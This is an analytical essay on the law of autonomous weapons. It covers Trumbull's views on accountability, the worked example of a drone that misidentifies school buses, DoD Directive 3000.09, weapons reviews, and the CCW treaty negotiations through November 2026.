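Trumbull thinks existing law can avoid the accountability gap many critics fear, in which an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians and no court can hold anyone responsible. Deliberate attacks are the easy case, since a commander who knowingly sends a drone against civilians commits a war crime, just as he would with a rifle. If nobody intended the harm, Trumbull would ask whether someone acted recklessly. A Red Cross commentary describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening."

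A court needs some idea of normal practice before it can call a decision reckless. Trumbull recommends that states develop professional norms and national rules of engagement for autonomous weapons, which would show when a commander had acted unreasonably. He adds that putting more emphasis on state responsibility, rather than individual responsibility, could help close the accountability gap. A state can owe reparation for violations by its armed forces even if no soldier is convicted.

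Human Rights Watch had been much more pessimistic in *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Bonnie Docherty. According to Brown (2017), the report found that criminal liability was likely only where humans had intended the violation. Liability for recklessness is a reasonable answer to part of this problem. It would cover a commander who had read that a weapon often mistook ambulances for trucks and used it near a hospital anyway. But the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness would often not be enough to convict at the International Criminal Court, though national courts may accept it.

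In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, agrees that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. But she argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that in those cases no one should face criminal charges. She proposes making states pay for such harm, much as tort law developed to deal with the accidents of the Industrial Revolution.

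Crootof and Trumbull both look to the state for accountability, but his approach may not cover the cases that worry her most. He reads the law as governing human decisions and requiring them to be reasonable. If the programmers, testers and commander all acted reasonably and the weapon still killed a family, it is not clear that anyone violated the law. Without a violation, the state would not be responsible either. Crootof treats the same deaths as a violation that calls for compensation. Trumbull could accept her proposal, but only as an addition to existing law.

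Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, also doubt that current doctrine is enough. Under command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for foreseeable violations by subordinates even without evidence that he shared their guilty state of mind. Jenks and Roff think this theory will have to change as militaries adopt artificial intelligence. The difficulty is that a drone has no state of mind and commits no crime for which its commander could answer.

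Others dispute how the debate compares people with machines. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects the idea that autonomous weapons are unacceptable because they are not human, and argues that they would be free of human biases and negative emotions. A reply in the same journal, *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), rejects the claim that machines will achieve unprecedented accuracy compared with humans. It also disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, inevitably leave accountability gaps.

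This second argument helps Trumbull. If gaps are avoidable, their size depends largely on the rules states write and how seriously they enforce them. But he leaves much of the writing and enforcement to the militaries whose officers would be judged under those rules, and the first commanders to use a new weapon would have few norms to guide them. Anderson and Waxman recognized in 2013 that shared norms would require governments to share information, and they urged the United States to resist its instinct for secrecy where it could. If armies keep their test results secret, outsiders will struggle to show that a commander knew of a defect.

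### The drone and the school bus

In November 2025, Trumbull worked through a concrete case in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a post for the Lieber Institute at West Point. He wrote it mainly for weapon designers, after a symposium of lawyers and technical experts.

He separates two kinds of uncertainty. One is whether the weapon will identify its target correctly, especially if it was trained on synthetic data or continues to learn after activation. The other is when and where it will strike. A drone searching a hundred square miles for a day might find an enemy tank in an empty field or in a crowded street, and the expected civilian harm would be very different. A bridge that was a military objective at launch may no longer be one several hours later.

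Trumbull believes neither kind of uncertainty makes a weapon unlawful by itself. Facts can also change while an ordinary long-range missile is in flight, and the law requires soldiers to make reasonable, good-faith judgments, not to be certain.

Trumbull imagines a drone that loiters over a chosen area until it detects an enemy armored vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In tests, the drone recognizes armored vehicles with 99 percent accuracy, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armored vehicle and attacks it.

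These two figures are not enough to work out how many of its strikes would be wrong, because that also depends on what the drones encounter. Suppose an army sends enough drones to attack everything they identify as a target, and the drones see each vehicle once. The vehicle numbers below are invented, and the strike numbers are averages.

| Armored vehicles | School buses | Correct strikes | Strikes on buses | Share of strikes that are wrong |
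|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9.9 | 0.2 | about 2% |
| 10 | 20 | 9.9 | 2 | about 17% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.9 | 10 | about 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 | 10 | about 91% |

The same drone could therefore be fairly accurate against an armored column in the desert and very inaccurate in a suburb. The risk to a civilian vehicle can also grow with repeated sightings. If each sighting of a bus carries a separate 10 percent risk of attack, a bus seen seven times has about a 52 percent chance of being attacked. The real risk could be lower if the drone tends to make the same judgment about the same bus each time. The tests Trumbull describes cover only one kind of civilian vehicle, so a commander would also want results for fire engines, farm machinery and trucks.

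Trumbull's first remedy is to use the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. This greatly reduces the likely loss of life and makes the attack easier to justify under proportionality, but it does not stop the drone from mistaking buses for armored vehicles. An empty school bus is still a civilian object, and the commander must still do what is feasible to verify the target. The commander would also need separate test results for night use, because the drone might perform better or worse in the dark.

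The second remedy is to find the schools in the area and program the drone not to fly within 500 feet of them. This does reduce errors, because it keeps the drone away from places where buses park. If the exclusion zones contained 95 of the 100 buses in the illustration, the five outside them would lead to an average of 0.5 wrong strikes, or about 5 percent of all strikes. The measure works best at night, when, as Trumbull notes, buses are generally in school parking lots. It works badly if the maps are out of date or drivers take their buses home.

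His third remedy is to use a smaller munition in cities, mainly to protect people near a correctly identified armored vehicle. This would reduce the harm from each explosion but not the number of buses hit, and it would do little for anyone inside a bus hit directly.

Trumbull concludes that these steps would give the operator confidence that the drone "will not strike civilian objects" or cause excessive collateral damage. The claim about collateral damage is plausible, but the claim about civilian objects goes too far, because only the exclusion zones directly reduce mistaken attacks and they cannot cover every bus. Another obvious precaution would be to have an operator check each target before the strike. That would make the drone semi-autonomous, like the South Korean sentry, and it might be impossible where the enemy jams communications. But a commander with a reliable link would need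 a good reason to skip the check.

The example also shows that Trumbull's recklessness standard works well when testing has identified a specific danger. A commander who read the drone's test results and sent it over a school district at eight in the morning would have accepted the possibility of hitting a full bus. If nobody had thought to test the drone on buses, the same attack might not be reckless. This is Crootof's problem again, although a court could still ask whether such limited testing was itself reckless.

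People also disagree about how specific a target must be. The law requires an attacker to direct a weapon at a specific military objective. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, noted that some people read this to include a class of targets, while others think an autonomous weapon needs one specific target. Trumbull's drone searches for any enemy armored vehicle in its area, so it would be unlawful on the stricter reading no matter how well the remedies worked.

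His case is also more demanding than most current uses of autonomous weapons. The Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that militaries already use these weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. But it warns that limits on where they may be used, and against which targets, are loosening.

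### What designers have to build

An operator can use Trumbull's remedies only if the drone has the necessary controls. He therefore asks designers to work out early how and when a human will need to exercise judgment, and to build weapons that allow it. The drone's operators would need to be able to limit the time and area of its search, program exclusion zones and adjust the munition. They would also need training to use these controls.

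He says the Pentagon adopted its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, because controls of this kind are needed. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), matches his quotation. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and it covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive also requires people who authorize or operate the weapons to use appropriate care, as the Department of Defense said when it released the text. This requirement gives a court at least a starting point for judging recklessness.

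The directive is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know how much human judgment is enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had kept the phrase from the 2012 version without clearing up its ambiguity. The US government has defended the vagueness, and a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls "appropriate" a "flexible term." Just Security points out that the standard does not require operators to have constant control of a weapon. Trumbull's list of controls is more concrete than the directive's rule, but it comes from one fairly simple drone.

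The wording may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper, still described the human-judgment rule as US policy.

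Congress may also put the rule into law. In June, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defense bill that would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without Congress, but not a statute. Trumbull had made a similar argument about detention reviews at Guantanamo.

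## Weapons reviews and the case for a limited treaty

In the 2020 article, Trumbull also considered how a state decides whether it may use a weapon at all, a decision that comes before the commander's. In an Article 36 weapons review, government lawyers assess whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. For a rifle or an ordinary bomb, they can work from the design, the test results and the army's plans for using it. They can assume that the thousandth bomb will behave much like the first.

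### Testing a weapon that learns

A weapon that learns undermines that assumption. It may adapt to its surroundings after testing, so lawyers could approve it based on test results that poorly predict how it will behave in battle.

To be 95 percent confident that a drone mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one, a state would need to run about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The result would hold only for that version of the software, in conditions like those of the tests. If the drone then learned from a month of fighting, the state would need new trials, and few armies could run thousands of them during a war.

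According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull rejected a universal testing standard as impractical because states reveal little about their reviews and would struggle to coordinate. He instead recommended "non-binding, good practices" such as quality control, testing, failsafe measures and training. He modeled these on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and Protocol V to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which deals with unexploded munitions left after a war.

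Armies have their own incentive to follow such practices, since a drone that attacks a tractor wastes a munition. That incentive weakens as drones get cheaper, and the farmer suffers most of the harm from the mistake. The secrecy that made Trumbull doubt a common standard would also stop outsiders from checking whether a state followed the voluntary practices. Human Rights Watch (June 2020) argued that voluntary best practices would not be enough and that states needed a binding treaty.

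### Three kinds of treaty

In July 2024 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report on the views of member states. He called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. In *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons*, published in Lawfare that October, Trumbull (2024) said negotiations in some forum seemed inevitable and asked what kind of treaty would be worth having.

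States could ban a category of autonomous weapon, as they did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Trumbull thinks this is unlikely to work because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. France reserves the term for a system that can change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework. Most states use a broader definition, which could cover the Harpy and various missile defenses already in service.

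He also objects that autonomy is a capability many kinds of weapon can have, and is not dangerous in itself. Autopilot has made flying safer, and a weapon that consistently distinguished soldiers from civilians would raise few legal concerns. Even a weapon that cannot always do so might be lawful in an area with few civilians. He concludes that the risks come mostly from poor technology and careless use, so it is hard to define the dangerous weapons in advance as a class.

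Alternatively, a treaty could impose a positive duty to maintain meaningful human control, an approach most states in the expert group support. This largely avoids the problem of definition, because the duty could apply to weapons with different degrees of autonomy. The United States and some others object that control is only one way of complying with the law. They also say the phrase is vague and wrongly suggests physical control. Trumbull gives the example of an anti-vehicle mine, which humans arguably do not control once they have laid it.

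He still finds some version of the duty appealing. A weapon that nobody can control endangers civilians, and it has no military use if it cannot be aimed at military objectives. The United States had already accepted similar language. In 2021 it signed a joint statement at the General Assembly that "the human element is and must remain central in the use of force." It also proposed, with nine other countries, that states develop autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control their effects in attacks, as the principles of distinction and proportionality require.

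Trumbull answers the complaint about vagueness by arguing that states already accept vague rules, including "all feasible precautions" and the ban on weapons that cause "superfluous injury." Such wording leaves governments some discretion, and their practice gradually clarifies what it means. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the phrase only because it is imprecise, but it does not settle what the phrase should require. In his later drone example, an operator chooses the search area, the hours and the exclusion zones but never sees the vehicle that the drone attacks. One government could call that meaningful control, another could say that nobody controlled the killing, and both could sign the treaty. The practice that later clarified the phrase would come mainly from the few armies that use these weapons.

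Trumbull prefers a treaty that requires due diligence. States would have to review their weapons, and might have to repeat the review during a weapon's life or before using it in a different environment. The treaty could also require them to test weapons rigorously, assess risks and train the people who use the weapons. The expert group already agrees that these safeguards matter, and its 2019 guiding principles call for weapons reviews and risk assessments. Yet Trumbull says very few states conduct weapons reviews. The United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so they have no duty under Article 36, though the United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy.

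Trumbull expects many governments in the Global South and Europe to oppose any treaty that contains only rules on testing and training, because they fear such rules would legitimize the weapons. He therefore accepts that some positive duty will be "a political imperative for most states," and thinks the United States should help write one that suits responsible military practice.

### The annex, and a seat at the table

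Trumbull again draws on Protocol V, one of his models in 2020, but for a different purpose. The protocol is a binding agreement with a non-binding technical annex that suggests best practices. An autonomous weapons treaty with the same structure would make the duties to review, test and train binding. Its annex could suggest ways to limit where and for how long a weapon operates, or to make it deactivate or destroy itself.

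The arrangement suits a technology that changes quickly, because states could accept a general duty without setting one technical method for every weapon. But it also makes the measures that would most protect civilians optional. A state could carry out the reviews and training the treaty required, ignore the advice on time limits, and send a drone to search for targets over a city for a week. The existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions would still apply to that attack, but the new treaty would add little to them.

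Trumbull thinks the United States should help shape the treaty's text even if it never joins. Without American input, other states might write a broader treaty that would damage the US reputation and make it harder for US forces to operate with allies that had joined. Such a treaty could also stigmatize weapons it did not prohibit, since military secrecy would make it hard to prove that a particular weapon complied. He argues that a carefully negotiated treaty would be unlikely to prohibit weapons of significant military value.

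Other governments may reasonably ask why they should make concessions to the United States when it might not ratify the resulting treaty. Trumbull answers that they should want a treaty that the United States, Russia and China could realistically join. This is a fair reason to invite American views, but those governments have little reason to weaken the text unless Washington signals that it would support a weaker one.

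### How his position moved

His 2020 recommendations had much in common with the US position at the time. That September, the US delegation told the expert group in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that it was not persuaded a new treaty was needed. It called existing law "a robust and coherent framework" and warned against codifying conclusions that new technology would make obsolete.

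The delegation wanted the group to collect good practices instead. It said legal advisers should take part throughout a weapon's development, and states should review modified weapons and significantly different uses of old ones. Reviewers should understand a weapon's likely effects in different settings, based on realistic tests. In the United States' opening statement for the same session, the delegation also proposed conclusions on accountability and on how people and machines should work together.

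In 2024 Trumbull still doubted that a ban would work and put reviews, testing and training first. But he now wanted some of those practices to be legal duties, and said the United States could build trust by acknowledging that new weapons may warrant new rules. He thought the United States could reasonably argue that full compliance with existing law should ease concerns about the weapons, but that this argument did not account for domestic politics in many countries or the "expressive function of international law," meaning its ability to declare what states condemn.

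This is consistent with the 2020 article, because existing law can govern a weapon and still benefit from a supplement. He did change his position on what governments should negotiate, and his new position went further than that of his former employer, the U.S. government. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* listed the United States in 2024 among the prominent countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

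### How much would new duties add?

Trumbull's case for a due-diligence treaty depends partly on how much the treaty would change. Russia and China are parties to Additional Protocol I, which already requires them to review weapons, so a new treaty would mostly add detail to that duty. It would add more for the five military powers he names, though how much depends on whether customary law, which binds states without a treaty, already requires them to review weapons.

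One argument that customary law already requires weapons reviews starts from the rule that no state may use an inherently indiscriminate weapon. A state can hardly obey that rule without checking its weapons, but this implies only some kind of check, not a formal review at a particular stage. A customary rule also needs widespread practice by states that believe the law requires it. Trumbull observes that few states conduct reviews, and an American statement of September 2020 described them as "a good practice," not an obligation. Both points are evidence against a customary rule. On that evidence, Trumbull has the better case that a treaty would create a new duty for the United States. If customary law already requires reviews, a treaty could still specify when states must repeat them.

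Enforcement is a more serious weakness. In 2020 Trumbull argued that a ban would be hard to verify, and a duty to carry out secret reviews would be hard to verify too. A state could report that it had tested a drone thoroughly without disclosing how often the drone attacked buses. A treaty could require states to publish their review procedures or exchange summaries of results. In 2020 the US delegation supported sharing good practices on reviews and, where appropriate, reviews of particular weapons, but with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. Those allowances could easily let states withhold the error rates that others would most want to see.

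### The case for prohibitions

Campaigners want a much broader treaty. In its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organizations and academic partners, called for a treaty that ensures meaningful human control and "rejects the automation of killing." In 2020 Human Rights Watch proposed that a treaty cover the development and production of the weapons as well as their use, and that it apply to police operations as well as war. The law of armed conflict does not govern ordinary policing, so better weapons reviews under that law would not address police use of these weapons.

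JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome of using force, and autonomous weapons that deliberately target people. An ICRC expert objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations."

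Trumbull mentions weapons designed to target humans as a category that states might ban, but his arguments don't apply well to it. States could ban autonomous attacks on people without agreeing that autonomy is bad in itself or giving up the Harpy and missile defenses. They also have practical reasons to treat people differently from tanks. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection from attack, and a sensor may not detect the change. A fighter without a uniform may look exactly like a civilian.

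His point about the setting still has some force. An autonomous gun in a border zone that civilians cannot enter poses less danger to them than one in a town, and a complete ban would treat the two alike. But the gun in the border zone would still have to recognize a soldier trying to surrender. The objection about human dignity would apply in both places, and testing would not answer it.

More broadly, he replies that a treaty without the military powers would change little. Anti-personnel mines had limited military value, so armies could give them up without losing much. Autonomous weapons can process data and act far faster than people, and states are spending huge sums on them. Trumbull accepts that a ban could gradually create a norm, as the mine treaty did, but expects it to have little practical effect for the foreseeable future. A ban might also end the discussions in Geneva and make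 armies that stayed outside the treaty less open about their weapons.

This is a strong argument about the near term but a weaker one for his own treaty. A modest treaty would also change little if the same powers refused to join, and so far they have resisted any binding treaty.

### Where the treaty talks stand

Support for new rules was broad before Trumbull wrote. In late 2023, 164 states backed an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, according to the ICRC. A later Assembly resolution, 79/62, welcomed the Secretary-General's report on the subject. The expert group was working under a 2023 mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Trumbull took this mandate as a sign that military powers might be more open to steps toward a treaty.

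By August 2026 the group had a draft report on its sessions since 2024, with a set of elements in paragraphs 25 to 46. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the elements for capturing much of the group's discussion and areas of convergence among states. In August, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their call for binding rules. They said the convention's review conference in November offered "the clearest path available," according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

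The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block the mandate under the consensus rule. The United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law covers autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

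States agreed instead that the expert group would draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will wait until it is drafted to decide whether to make it binding. The US delegation had taken a similar position in September 2020, telling the group that "form must follow function." The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward." The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

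Guterres's 2026 deadline will therefore pass without a treaty. Trumbull's forecast is harder to judge. He wrote that negotiations on a binding instrument were likely to begin "within the next few years," but two years later the convention's parties have not opened them, and his description of a treaty as "seemingly inevitable" looks too confident. He also predicted that the United States would almost certainly insist on a non-binding instrument, and that such a text could still become the basis for a treaty. The new mandate leaves room for that, and if states turn the group's text into a protocol in 2028, his forecast will look about right.

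The mandate also gives his own proposal a plausible opening, because the group can draft duties on reviews, testing and training before any state has to accept them as binding. But Russia's claim that existing law is enough would count against even those duties, and many states that want a treaty would reject a text with no prohibition or requirement of human control.

Some campaigners no longer want to wait for the group. Max Tegmark, who chairs a nonprofit that campaigns against the weapons, called the outcome an "empty agreement" in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere." The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by a vote, so no single government could block them. The treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The United States would have to decide whether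 to take part in talks it could not veto.
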